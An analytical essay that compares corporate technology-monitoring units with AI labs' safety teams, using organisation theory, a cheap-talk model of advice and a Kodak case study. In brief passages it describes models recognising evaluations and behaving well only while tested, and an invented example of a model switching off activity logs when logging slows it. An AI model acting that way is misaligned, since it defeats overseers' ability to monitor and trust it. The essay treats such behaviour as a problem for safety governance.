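# Why corporate technology monitoring was ignored, and whether AI labs' safety teams face the same risk

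## What technology monitoring and an AI lab's safety function do

Technology intelligence is the work of collecting, assessing and passing on information about technological change so that a company can act on it. Large companies began to set up units for this work in the 1970s. *Implementing High-Technology Intelligence at National Level Organizations* (Majidfar, Taghva et al., 2013) cites studies showing that only a few companies did it systematically in the 1970s and 1980s, and that their attempts often failed. A common complaint is that companies did not act on the units' recommendations.

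AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models, employ people whose position looks similar to that of corporate technology monitoring staff. They test models for danger, report what they find and propose safeguards, but often somebody else decides what happens to the model. Here, "safety function" covers all their teams, which go by names such as preparedness, alignment, safeguards and red team.

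A technology monitor protects the company's own future, and a company that ignores a good warning eventually suffers for it. An AI lab's safety function also protects people outside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most of the victims would have no connection with the lab. Managers who ignore a safety finding may therefore never suffer more than a small part of the harm, which gives them less reason to listen than a manufacturer has. They do have some selfish reasons to listen, since OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the things a sufficiently capable model could hack.

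### The technology intelligence unit

The University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing (IfM) has studied these units for years. IfM's *Technology Intelligence* defines the activity as the "capture and delivery" of technological information, as part of how an organisation becomes aware of threats and opportunities. This definition includes delivering the information but not getting anyone to act on it. According to Majidfar and colleagues, most authors distinguish scanning from monitoring. Scanning means reading widely in the hope of noticing something new, while monitoring means following a known technology, such as battery chemistry, over time.

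The fullest description of a technology monitoring unit's routine work comes from Ashton (2020), *Intelligent Technology Scanning*. It is a practitioner's guide, so it describes how a well-run unit should work rather than how the average one did. The work starts with interviews, in which staff ask managers what they need to know, such as where a competitor's plants are or what its new production line costs to run. Ashton recommends sending two interviewers so that nothing gets missed, and warns that managers do not always know what they need.

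Staff then collect information from the company's own researchers, suppliers, customers, professors and retired employees. They go to trade fairs, read journals and sometimes take a rival's product apart. They also read a lot of patents. Ernst (2003) explains in *Patent information for strategic technology management* that patents are useful because they are available even for companies that publish no figures on their research, and because an analyst can sort them by business unit, product, technical field or inventor. A cluster of filings in one field shows where a competitor's engineers have been working, but not when a product will arrive. Ashton notes that the developments a patent leads to can be far in the future.

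Technology monitoring produces one-page alerts, newsletters, trip reports, long assessments of a single technology and forecasts. Ashton wants the main message at the top, followed by the facts, the sources and their reliability, the assumptions, an interpretation and a recommendation with reasons. In his example, a company's rival is about to launch an automation product. He considers a report weak if it only passes on the news that experts expect the product to revolutionise the market. It should also include early performance data suggesting that the product could draw customers away within three months of launch, and set out options, such as starting research to overtake the rival, or advertising more and competing for as long as possible before leaving the market.

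The readers are product managers, heads of research, planners and, for the larger questions, the chief executive. Their most important decision here is how to spend the company's research money, including which projects to fund, which technologies to buy in and which old lines to drop. This makes the unit's position delicate. As Ashton points out, following a recommendation takes time and resources, which the rest of the organisation has to supply. For example, a monitor who recommends a new electronics laboratory is in practice asking another department to give up some of its resources.

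IfM's *Technology intelligence services* reports that even clear, relevant and well-presented findings did not always lead to action. It draws on research with twelve global companies, ranging from 800 to more than 250,000 employees. Every company interviewed had trouble getting its insights across to senior decision-makers. One interviewee complained of managers who think everything is on the internet and you can just Google it. These accounts seem to come from people on the intelligence side, who are unlikely to blame the quality of their own reports. I would not read them as proof that the managers were wrong, but they do show that the problem continued after the 1970s.

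The same companies could rarely tell whether their units were useful. It is easy to count the patents that staff have read, but very few of the companies measured the long-term effect on the firm, and those that did often relied on a "feel" for it. Success on a single project is also an imperfect measure because, as IfM observes, a project can go badly when a decision-maker resists a good insight.

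### The safety function

A technology monitor tracks what people outside the company are inventing, while an AI lab's safety team examines the lab's own product, often before anyone outside knows it exists.

Part of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities, or what a model could do if somebody, or the model itself, put it to harmful use. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by being able to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Testers have to measure the model's best performance, which is hard because a model may do worse on a test than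 in real use. Where they cannot rule this out, OpenAI's rules allow them to assume a cautious upper bound of what the model can do.

Alignment tests, by contrast, measure what a model tends to do when given the chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods. Testers put the model through fixed sets of test situations, monitor its behaviour during training and in use, and run adversarial audits, in which they try hard to provoke bad behaviour. A known weakness of the fixed tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

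The monitoring works more like an alarm system than like report writing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it watches. I can find nothing like that instruction to pause in Ashton's account of technology intelligence. But the instruction applies only to a particular activity that looks dangerous at the time, and the larger decision about whether to release a model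 is made elsewhere.

The safety function writes reports and proposes safeguards for the bigger questions. The lab keeps some of these reports internal and publishes others with the model. The report that OpenAI (2026) published with GPT-6 Astra describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra lists safeguards, including training the model to refuse more requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on Risk Reports, with sections on publication, redaction and outside review.

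At OpenAI, the main internal reader is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. These documents are safety frameworks, a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen when a model has them.

### The decisions at stake

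OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safety work for each. Safety findings bear on four decisions during these stages.

The earliest decision is whether to continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In August 2026, before the paper came out, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in this kind of training on the latest models it intended to deploy, after a security incident and early signs of dangerous cyber skills in Astra. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

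The next stage is internal deployment, the lab's own use of a model before release or without any release. It is easy to forget because no customer sees it. But OpenAI counted its internal deployments among its highest-risk uses because a lab's engineers may connect the model to company code, sensitive systems and networks. Testing may still be incomplete at this point. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's questionnaire for AI companies, includes a question about whether outside testers finished before or after broad internal deployment.

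The release decision, whether to offer a model to people outside the lab, differs from technology monitoring mostly in speed. A monitor can watch a technology for years before it matters. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations over "the past few days", that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would expand its testing and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

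The last decision is whether to withdraw a model that people already use. By then the evidence comes mostly from real use, and customers have built the model into their own work, so I expect this to be the hardest decision for a safety team to win. A lab that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) cannot recall the copies.

### Five steps from a finding to a change in conduct

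A technology monitoring unit or an AI lab's safety team can make a difference only if somebody detects a fact, interprets it, tells the right people, decides what to do and follows through.

In an invented example, the technology monitor at a maker of mechanical pressure gauges notices that two rivals have filed forty patents on silicon sensors in three years (detect). She works out that such sensors could undercut the company's gauges on price within six years (interpret). Before the autumn budget round, she gives the research director a short report recommending that a fifth of the gauge laboratory's money go to electronics (deliver). The budget committee agrees to a tenth (decide). The laboratory then has to hire electronics engineers and start the project (follow through), but by spring the head of the gauge division may well have borrowed those engineers to fix a fault on the existing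 production line.

In an invented example from an AI lab, a tester runs a new model through 200 simulated office tasks, and in six of them the model switches off the activity log (detect). This could be a bug in the simulation, so the team reads the transcripts, repeats the tasks in a corrected version and concludes that the model turns logging off when logging slows it down (interpret). Four days before the lab's engineers are due to get the model, the team writes to the executive in charge and proposes keeping it away from live systems until the researchers have retrained it (deliver). The executive gives the engineers the model on schedule, but allows it only to read live systems, not change them (decide). Somebody must then set those permissions and refuse the first group that asks for an exception to meet a deadline (follow through).

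In both stories the unit handles the first three steps and depends on other people for the last two. Ashton's own five-step process for technology intelligence reflects this, since it starts with assessing the customer's needs and ends once the customer has received and discussed the report. Majidfar and colleagues do include applying the information in how such a system creates value, which seems right to me, since a report that nobody applies has created none. Both stories also end in compromises, which makes it awkward to count how often a unit gets its way.

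### How a finding can fail

A finding can fail to change anything for at least five reasons, and giving the unit the right to decide would remove only some of them.

| The finding is | What goes wrong | Where | Would the right to decide help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | The unit misses the danger or misreads it | Detect, interpret | No, it would put more force behind a mistake |
| Late | The answer arrives after the budget round or the launch | Any of the first three steps | Only if the unit can make others wait |
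| Unread | The report never reaches the people who decide, or they do not take it in | Deliver | Largely, since people read letters from someone who can stop their project |
| Overruled | The people who decide understand the finding and choose otherwise | Decide | Yes |
| Not carried out | The decision goes the unit's way and conduct stays the same | Follow through | Only if the unit can also check |

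An overruled finding has no effect, but the people who overruled it may have been right. A monitor who predicts ten technological revolutions will be wrong about several of them, and a company that funded a response to all ten would soon run out of money. Caution has drawbacks for AI labs too. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards.

All five failures look the same to an outsider, because in each case there was a report and nothing changed. To tell them apart, you need to know what the report contained, when it arrived, who read it and how they replied, and companies seldom publish that.

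Decoupling and capture describe what can happen to a unit over years, rather than to a single report. Decoupling is a lasting gap between what a unit or policy is officially for and what the organisation does, as when a company funds a unit for a decade but ignores its reports. Capture is the opposite failure, in which the unit comes to share the aims of the people it should challenge. A captured unit may have most of its recommendations accepted because it has stopped making unwelcome ones.

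The question of whether AI labs ignore their safety teams therefore narrows to two. The first is whether a safety function with sound, timely findings but no right to decide will, over the years, make little difference to a lab's decisions about training, internal deployment, release and withdrawal. If so, the second is whether the missing right to decide is the cause. The history of technology monitoring gives a reason to keep these questions separate. Researchers who divide that history into three generations of practice blame much of the early failure on a missing link between research and long-term corporate strategy, and giving the monitors a veto would not have created that link.

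## What organisation theory predicts when those who advise do not decide

Sociologists and economists offer different explanations for why a company might pay people to warn it and then ignore their warnings. One from sociologists is that the money is well spent because the unit helps the company simply by existing. One from economists is that managers listen but discount what they hear because they know the adviser wants something different from what they want. Neither explanation assumes that anyone is stupid, but they imply different remedies.

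### Units that a company keeps for appearances

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many departments exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Investors, courts and employees trust a company that has these departments, and one without them risks looking negligent. The paper's examples include research and development units, safety departments, and No Smoking signs, which protect a company from charges of negligence even if everyone smokes. Companies also hire economists, whose analyses reassure investors although "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can cite the analysis as evidence that they were prudent.

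This protection works best when the report is reassuring, or at least vague. A safety report that clearly advises against a release is awkward for managers who went ahead with it, so a team that a lab keeps for appearances is likely to feel some pressure to write less clearly.

The departments an organisation is expected to have often get in the way of its daily work. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations deal with this by decoupling the two, which means keeping both but loosening the connection between them. Managers leave the professionals alone, set vague goals, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. Hospitals, for instance, treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure. People in such an organisation can be entirely sincere. They assume their colleagues are doing their jobs and consider it rude to check.

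Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to judge, and they included research and development units in that group. The companies that IfM studied fit the description well, because they could rarely tell whether their intelligence units were useful. A safety team fits it even better, because its success often means that an accident did not happen. But Meyer and Rowan did not test their propositions in the 1977 paper, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse.

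Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

Companies sometimes adopt a policy without carrying it out, as some did with share buybacks. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed these programmes over six years and found that only some companies carried them out. The programmes were more likely to remain largely symbolic where top executives had power over their boards.

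Organisations do follow rules on auditing. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites Michael Power's work on how organisations set up audit committees and audit officers to manage outside auditors. The audits take place, but they are kept separate from the rest of the organisation and are only loosely connected to its main goals. An AI lab would be in the same position if it ran every test in its safety framework on schedule but its models recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. An inspector who checked only whether the lab had followed its rules would find no problem.

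Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential problem today. They expect it to complicate internal structures, keep organisations in constant reform and divert resources from core goals. A lab that keeps rewriting its safety framework might therefore be showing a symptom of this decoupling, or it might just be learning, since the models keep changing.

The existence of a document is little evidence of how an organisation uses it. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. What the leaders called a strategic plan varied enormously, and some organisations never put theirs into practice. A gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, does not prove bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359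 interviews about 17 multinationals. They found that where firms responded locally without firm-wide coordination, decoupling could be deliberate or could emerge without intent.

### Why an executive discounts a safety lead

The economists' explanation comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models an adviser who knows more than the person who decides. In an AI lab, the adviser would be the safety team and the decision-maker would be the lab's leadership.

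Suppose that the danger of a new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the safety lead knows the number. She sends a message to an executive, who then chooses a level of caution. He wants the caution to equal the danger, while she wants it to equal the danger plus a bias, b. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the caution they wanted and the caution he chose. Sending a message adds nothing to her loss, whatever it says, and the executive cannot check it. The "bias" is only the gap between their targets, and the executive's target could equally be the wrong one.

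If b is 0.2 and the danger is 0.5, the safety lead wants a caution of 0.7. If the executive believed her numbers, she would report 0.7. But he knows she wants extra caution, so he would subtract 0.2, and she would then have a reason to report 0.9. Her exact numbers soon become uninformative. She can still credibly report a range, such as "low" or "high", as long as the ranges are far enough apart that exaggerating would lead to more caution than even she wants.

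The executive responds to each range by choosing its midpoint. At the border between two ranges, the safety lead must be indifferent between his two responses, or she would shift the border. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be below 1 because all the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1. The largest whole number N that meets this condition is the maximum number of distinct messages the safety lead can convey.

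The executive's expected loss is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is what he would lose if the N ranges were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. If he instead hands over the decision, the safety lead always chooses the danger plus b, and his loss is b².

| Bias b | Distinct messages N | Executive's loss if he keeps the decision | His loss if he hands it over |
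|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.09 |

With a bias of 0.05, the safety lead can report only that the danger is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. This scale is crude even though she and the executive almost agree, and he loses more than six times as much as he would by letting her decide.

With a bias of 0.2, she has two messages left, "below 0.1" and "above 0.1". He answers the first with a caution of 0.05 and the second with 0.55. Even if she has found a danger of 0.95, he responds with only 0.55, because she would have sent the same message about any danger above 0.1. Her reassurance is therefore more precise than her warnings. An eager product manager who wants less caution than the executive would give precise warnings and vague reassurance, so the executive should take a warning from that manager very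 seriously.

With a bias of 0.3, only one message is left, and it conveys no information, so the executive ignores her and always chooses 0.5. For the first time in the table, he is right to keep the decision, because her caution would lead to a slightly larger loss than his own ignorance. Keeping the decision becomes better for him once the bias exceeds about 0.29. In this version of the model, handing over the decision is better for him whenever he can learn anything from her advice.

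Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that the person in charge should hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate unless the conflict of interest between them is large compared with the uncertainty. Few executives do this, and Dessein and Holden (2021) offer a reason. In their model, people enjoy making decisions and so hoard the right to make them, especially at the top of the hierarchy.

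One compromise is to give the decision to an intermediary, which Dessein finds is best in some cases. With a bias of 0.3, an intermediary whose target lies halfway between the two people would reduce the executive's loss to 0.066, which is better than either figure in the table. The executive would reduce it further, to 0.054, by letting the safety lead choose any level of caution up to 0.7. A lab could copy this by letting its safety team impose a delay of up to six weeks, for example, without asking anyone. Dessein also finds that handing over a decision while keeping a right to veto it usually leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict is extreme, probably because people who expect a veto propose what will pass.

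The table shows the best outcome the two can hope for. Wolitzky notes that there is always another equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the executive ignores every message, the safety lead has no reason to word them carefully, and if she doesn't, he is right to ignore them. A unit could stay in this equilibrium for years, and to outsiders it would look just like one the company keeps for appearances.

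*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory tests in which advisers consistently revealed more than the theory allows, perhaps because people dislike lying or are not very good at it. But as predicted, less information got through as the two sides' preferences diverged, and average payoffs were close to the prediction.

### Where the model fits an AI lab badly

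The executive in the theoretical model cannot check what his adviser tells him, but an executive at a lab often can. If the safety team shows him a working cyberattack that the new AI model wrote, he does not have to trust the team's motives. Wolitzky assigns such verifiable information to a different kind of theoretical model, because the adviser can no longer send the same message regardless of the truth. Safety teams therefore have a good reason to spend time on demonstrations. But the biggest questions usually need judgement as well. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities rested partly on expert assessments, which an executive can discount if he thinks his experts are too nervous.

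A safety lead also has more than one number to report. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who always wants the customer to buy. The seller cannot credibly praise both goods, but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and benefits both sides. Similarly, a safety lead who always asks for more caution may still be believed when she ranks two models by danger or explains which of five safeguards matters most. Outside testers can help too, because the executive can compare their account of the same model with hers, which makes exaggeration riskier for both.

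The executive in the model also cannot commit in advance to a rule for deciding. A safety framework is an attempt to make such a commitment, and theory suggests that making one benefits the executive himself. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) cites a result that a decision-maker who can commit to letting an arbitrator decide, based on the adviser's messages, does strictly better than one who cannot. The benefit disappears if everybody expects the lab to rewrite the rule once it becomes inconvenient.

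The most serious problem is that the executive's loss leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the public wants exactly as much caution as the safety lead does. With a bias of 0.3, the executive prefers to keep the decision, but this costs the public 0.173, while handing it over would cost the public nothing. In this example, the public is better off with the safety lead deciding even if it wants only about 0.012 more caution than the executive does. If the public wants less caution than the executive does, for example because it is waiting for a useful medical model, it is better off if he keeps the decision. Working out who should decide therefore requires knowing what people outside the lab would want.

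The model also leaves out time and attention. The safety lead already knows the danger, and the executive reads every message before he acts, so the model excludes the late and unread findings that often troubled technology monitoring.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which projects are good. A boss who has learned nothing will approve the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough, because choosing a project without information could be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, although formal authority stays with the boss. But if the boss investigates everything and often overrules subordinates,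 they have less reason to investigate.

This is good news for a safety team, which usually knows more about a model's dangers than the chief executive does. But a busy boss approves the proposal in front of him, which at an AI lab will often be the product team's launch plan. The safety team's knowledge gives it real authority only if someone has to consult the team before the plan reaches him. A right to be consulted at that stage may therefore matter more than its formal status suggests.

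Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that formal authority resides only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. They add that bosses can still delegate informally, through promises they keep because they would lose too much later by breaking them. If a chief executive has told the safety team that it can block a release, the promise will probably hold for small releases, where overriding the team would gain little and damage trust. The temptation to break it is greatest when the lab has a very valuable model and a rival is about to launch. A team's record of blocking minor models is therefore weak evidence of whether it could block a major one.

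### Integration or independence

The usual remedy in technology management is integration, in which the people who monitor technology plan research jointly with corporate management. Their reports then arrive before the budget round, answer questions that someone has asked, and go to people who already know the monitoring staff. Decoupling theory supports this, since an isolated unit is easy to ignore. The audit offices that Power described had their own staff and a clear task but remained loosely connected to the organisation's main goals.

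The opposite remedy is to make the internal team independent, with a separate budget, protection from dismissal and direct access to the board. Banks have tried something like this with their risk officers. Westphal and Zajac found that symbolic share buyback programmes were more common where executives had power over boards. This gives the remedy some support, although the finding concerns the independence of the board rather than of an internal team.

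The main argument against integration is that it leads to capture. People who sit in every launch meeting, hold shares in the lab and like their colleagues may gradually come to want what those colleagues want. In the model of advice, however, this makes the public better off. With a bias of 0.2 and a public that wants what the safety lead originally wanted, the public loses 0.101 while the executive discounts her advice. If she adopts his target completely, she has no more reason to exaggerate, so he learns the exact danger and the public's loss falls to 0.04.

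This result depends on the safety lead already knowing about the danger. A real team has to look for it, and a team that shares the product group's hopes will probably search less thoroughly, stop earlier and accept the reassuring explanation of an odd transcript. Even a team that has kept its own aims may drift towards studying what the executive already worries about, because that is where it can have influence. Capture therefore does most of its damage in the first two of the five steps, detecting and interpreting, which the model treats as already complete.

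Independence and integration conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they help at different points in the five steps. Independence matters most while a team is choosing what to test and interpreting the results, and integration helps when the team reports its findings and when somebody has to carry out the decision. A lab could include its safety staff in planning a training run from the start, while a board committee sets their pay and an outside group repeats some of their tests. The decision itself is the hard part, because a team that helped design the launch plan may find it difficult to oppose it.

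### Signs of decoupling, capture and influence

Several kinds of evidence together are more useful than the acceptance rate alone, because even a captured team can have all its recommendations accepted.

| Evidence | Decoupling | Capture | Working influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome findings | Common | Rare | Some, often before plans are final |
| The lab's response to them | Polite thanks and no change | Seldom needed | Delays, extra safeguards or a refusal with reasons |
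| Outside testers | Find the problems that the team reported, still there | Find problems that the team missed or played down | Find few surprises, and see that fixes work |
| Complaints from former staff | Nobody listened | Colleagues softened the findings | Particular decisions were wrong |
| Checks on follow-through | Nobody makes them | The team makes them and everything passes | Somebody makes them and sometimes finds failures |

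Several of these signs are ambiguous. Engineers who know that the safety team will object to something may fix it before the team writes a report. The record then contains few unwelcome findings, just as it would under capture, and only outside testing can distinguish the two cases. Former staff who complain that nobody listened may have been wrong about the danger. A refusal with reasons could come from an executive who weighed the finding carefully, or from one who had a lawyer write a justification. And a lab with means–ends decoupling can pass every check on follow-through, because it did what its rules required.

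The most informative cases are those where the safety team and the product team disagreed, the decision was expensive, and the lab had no other reason to make it. A three-week delay is much weaker evidence if the lab was short of computing power that month anyway.

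## Case studies of companies: three generations of technology intelligence

Theories of advice give reasons why managers might ignore a monitor, but only a case study can show where a particular recommendation stopped. The most influential account of why so many recommendations stopped began in management consulting. In 1991 Philip Roussel, Kamal Saad and Tamara Erickson, consultants at Arthur D. Little, published *Third Generation R&D*, which sorts the ways companies run research and development into three generations. *The evolution of Third Generation R&D* (Roussel, Saad and Erickson, 1991), an article, describes the goal as a partnership between researchers and the rest of the company in both strategy and daily operations.

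Eckhard Lichtenthaler, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH), applied the scheme to technology intelligence in a 2003 paper, *Third generation management of technology intelligence processes*. His doctoral thesis, *Organisation der Technology Intelligence* (2000), had covered large international technology companies, and *Technology intelligence processes in leading European and North American multinationals* followed in 2004. *The choice of technology intelligence methods in multinationals* (2005) draws on exploratory case studies of 25 leading European and North American companies that made drugs, telecommunications equipment, cars or machinery. Because the thesis dates from 2000, the practices he describes are probably from the 1990s or earlier. Exploratory case studies are good for finding patterns and suggesting causes, but not for estimating how common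 they are.

### Central research on its own

In the first generation, a company's researchers chose their own projects. TU Delft's *Abstract Third Generation R&D*, which summarises two chapters of the 1991 book, describes general managers who saw research as an overhead cost. They took little part in choosing projects, and their only real power was to approve or refuse the next year's budget. Companies divided their laboratories by scientific or engineering discipline, and any match between the laboratories' output and the needs of the business was haphazard.

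Companies put technology monitoring into the same central research departments. According to Lichtenthaler, they had no long-term strategy against which monitors could judge a new technology, and central research had little contact with the divisions that would have to use it. The monitors also made weak recommendations and presented them badly. Their work had little effect on how companies spent their research money.

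Such a recommendation would probably stop with the research managers to whom monitors reported. They could start a project but could not build a factory or hire a sales force to make and sell the result. General managers could do both, but they saw research as one line in a budget, and they could learn nothing from that line about silicon sensors.

First-generation monitors had nobody outside the laboratory who wanted their results, and their recommendations were not good enough to change such a person's mind. A lack of power does not fully explain their problem. Researchers had more control over research then than they did afterwards, so the monitors' own superiors already had the right to decide what the laboratories worked on.

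### Research for the business units

In the second generation, companies tried to bring research closer to the business by treating business units as its customers. A division that sells washing machines, for example, orders research from the laboratory and expects something it can use. TU Delft calls this a transitional state. Researchers and business managers talk more, and managers try to measure what the research achieves, but strategic thinking covers single projects rather than the whole company.

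The customers do not know what they will want. Marketing staff generally have little idea what the market will need in five years, and researchers have little direct access to market information. According to Lichtenthaler, technology intelligence in this generation concentrated on short-term needs. Companies were unreceptive to recommendations about emerging technologies because nobody had made long-term plans that included these technologies. The specialists were also less effective because they had to follow a tightly controlled procedure for collecting and analysing information.

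A monitor in a company like this could write an excellent report that nobody acts on. The head of the washing machine division may fully agree that a new kind of motor will replace the present one in ten years. But she also knows that she will have another job by then and that the research would come out of her budget now, so she has no reason to fund it.

An AI lab could end up in the same position if its product teams decided what the safety staff worked on. The staff would get quick answers about whether next month's model gives out dangerous chemistry advice. They would find it much harder to get computing power to study a danger that might appear in two years, because no product team would have asked for that work.

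### Joint planning without a veto

In the third generation, general managers and research managers decide together what research the company does, when, why and how much. They try to build a balanced portfolio of projects across all the business units, rather than filling separate orders from each. According to TU Delft, these companies also like to work in a matrix, in which a researcher typically answers to both a project leader and the head of a discipline.

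Lichtenthaler describes a similar change in monitoring. People across the company watch for new technologies, and specialists coordinate them instead of doing all the watching themselves. The people who will need a finding help produce it, so it is less likely to surprise them or be in a form they cannot use. This fits the wider literature. Majidfar and colleagues report that early writers mostly recommended one central unit, and later ones added temporary projects and informal contacts. Lichtenthaler found that only a few companies had reached this stage, though others were gradually moving towards it. He also pointed to a timing problem, because the analysis and the planning round often do not coincide.

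The table compares the three generations. The entries on who received findings and where they stopped are partly inferences from who controlled the money.

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the research agenda | Central research | Business units, as customers | Corporate and technology managers together |
| Who monitors | Staff in central research | Specialists with a fixed procedure | People across the company, with specialists coordinating |
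| Who receives the findings | Research managers | Managers with short-term needs | The people who plan research jointly |
| Where a recommendation tends to stop | At the laboratory door, if it gets that far | With a manager who has no use for it yet | At a joint decision to do something else |
| What the monitor can do then | Write another report | Look for another customer | Argue again in the next planning round |

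The monitor has no veto in this scheme. The partnership is between managers, and according to TU Delft's summary, only senior management has the authority to mobilise resources. A monitor in a third-generation company takes part in planning and may be very influential there, but if the other participants prefer the old technology, the company keeps it.

People who studied the early failures closely recommended better connections and better work rather than a right to decide, which is some evidence about what caused those failures. But their advice to manufacturers is weak evidence about whether a veto would help an AI safety team. Technology monitors mostly want their company to start something, such as a new laboratory or product line, and a veto can't achieve that. It is better suited to a safety team, which often wants the lab to stop or wait.

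### Kodak's warning

Before digital photography arrived, Eastman Kodak controlled almost 70% of the American film market, with gross margins on film of close to 70%, according to the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and is the standard example of a company that received a warning and did nothing about it. The most detailed history, Vinokurova and Kapoor's *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), makes it hard to believe that Kodak did nothing. It draws on interviews with 27 people involved in Kodak's decisions and nearly fifty years of annual reports, along with speeches, technical reports and forecasting models.

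Kodak did not need a monitor to learn that photography without film was possible, because one of its own engineers, Steve Sasson, had built a portable digital camera in 1975. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it, because the pictures were poor, the camera would have been expensive, and managers doubted that anyone wanted to look at photographs on a television. On 24 August 1981, Sony, which had no film business to protect, demonstrated an electronic still camera called the Mavica in Tokyo. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a large photo-finishing company asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should be worried. Barabba then led an extensive study of digital photography, with the support of Kodak's chief executive (detect).

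Barabba's study found that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. Kodak already had forecasts from 1978 that put the replacement in the 2000s, and their timing proved more accurate. Ten years after the study, Kodak released a digital camera for professionals at $20,000 or more and sold 974 of them in about three years. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not pass a million until 1999. The study correctly predicted the shift to digital, and a decade was a sensible time to prepare, but a company that had built factories for a mass market in 1991 would have lost a great deal of money.

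The study seems to have reached the right people (deliver), since the chief executive had backed it, but how much it influenced them is less clear. Vinokurova and Kapoor trace Kodak's change of attitude to Sony's demonstration, which every senior manager would have heard about without Barabba telling them. Kodak's actions after 1981 may therefore have been a response to a competitor rather than to the study.

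Kodak responded (decide). Fortune's *Embattled Kodak Enters the Electronic Age* (1983) reported that three quarters of the following year's money for new research projects would go into electronics, and that Kodak was hiring ten electrical engineers for every chemical engineer. In 1984 the company set up a consumer electronics unit and began offering employees $25,000 in seed money for promising start-ups, more than half of which worked on digital technology. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels.

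But for ordinary customers, Kodak planned to combine electronics with film, so that people would keep buying film while getting some of the benefits of digital pictures. In 1982 it showed a device that displayed negatives on a television screen. This later became the Photo CD, a disc of high-quality scans that customers could order when they had a film developed. The player cost at least $350.

The compromise went badly in practice. The Photo CD's designers had intended it for businesses that used a lot of pictures, such as estate agents. Kodak sold it to consumers instead, because the consumer division was its largest and had the money for a launch, but consumers did not want it. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese companies launched a new film system with some digital features. They expected to sell eight million cameras the next year but sold fewer than half that many. Kodak lost $440 million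 on its digital projects in 1997, the year its chief executive had expected them to break even.

Kodak went on to have the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, but it struggled to make money from the cameras, and smartphones soon took over most of their uses. Kodak is therefore an awkward example of a company ignoring its monitors, because the warning was sound and early, the chief executive knew about it, and the company spent decades acting on it. Ashton makes the general point that even a successful early warning may not be enough, because managers still have to turn it into an advantage.

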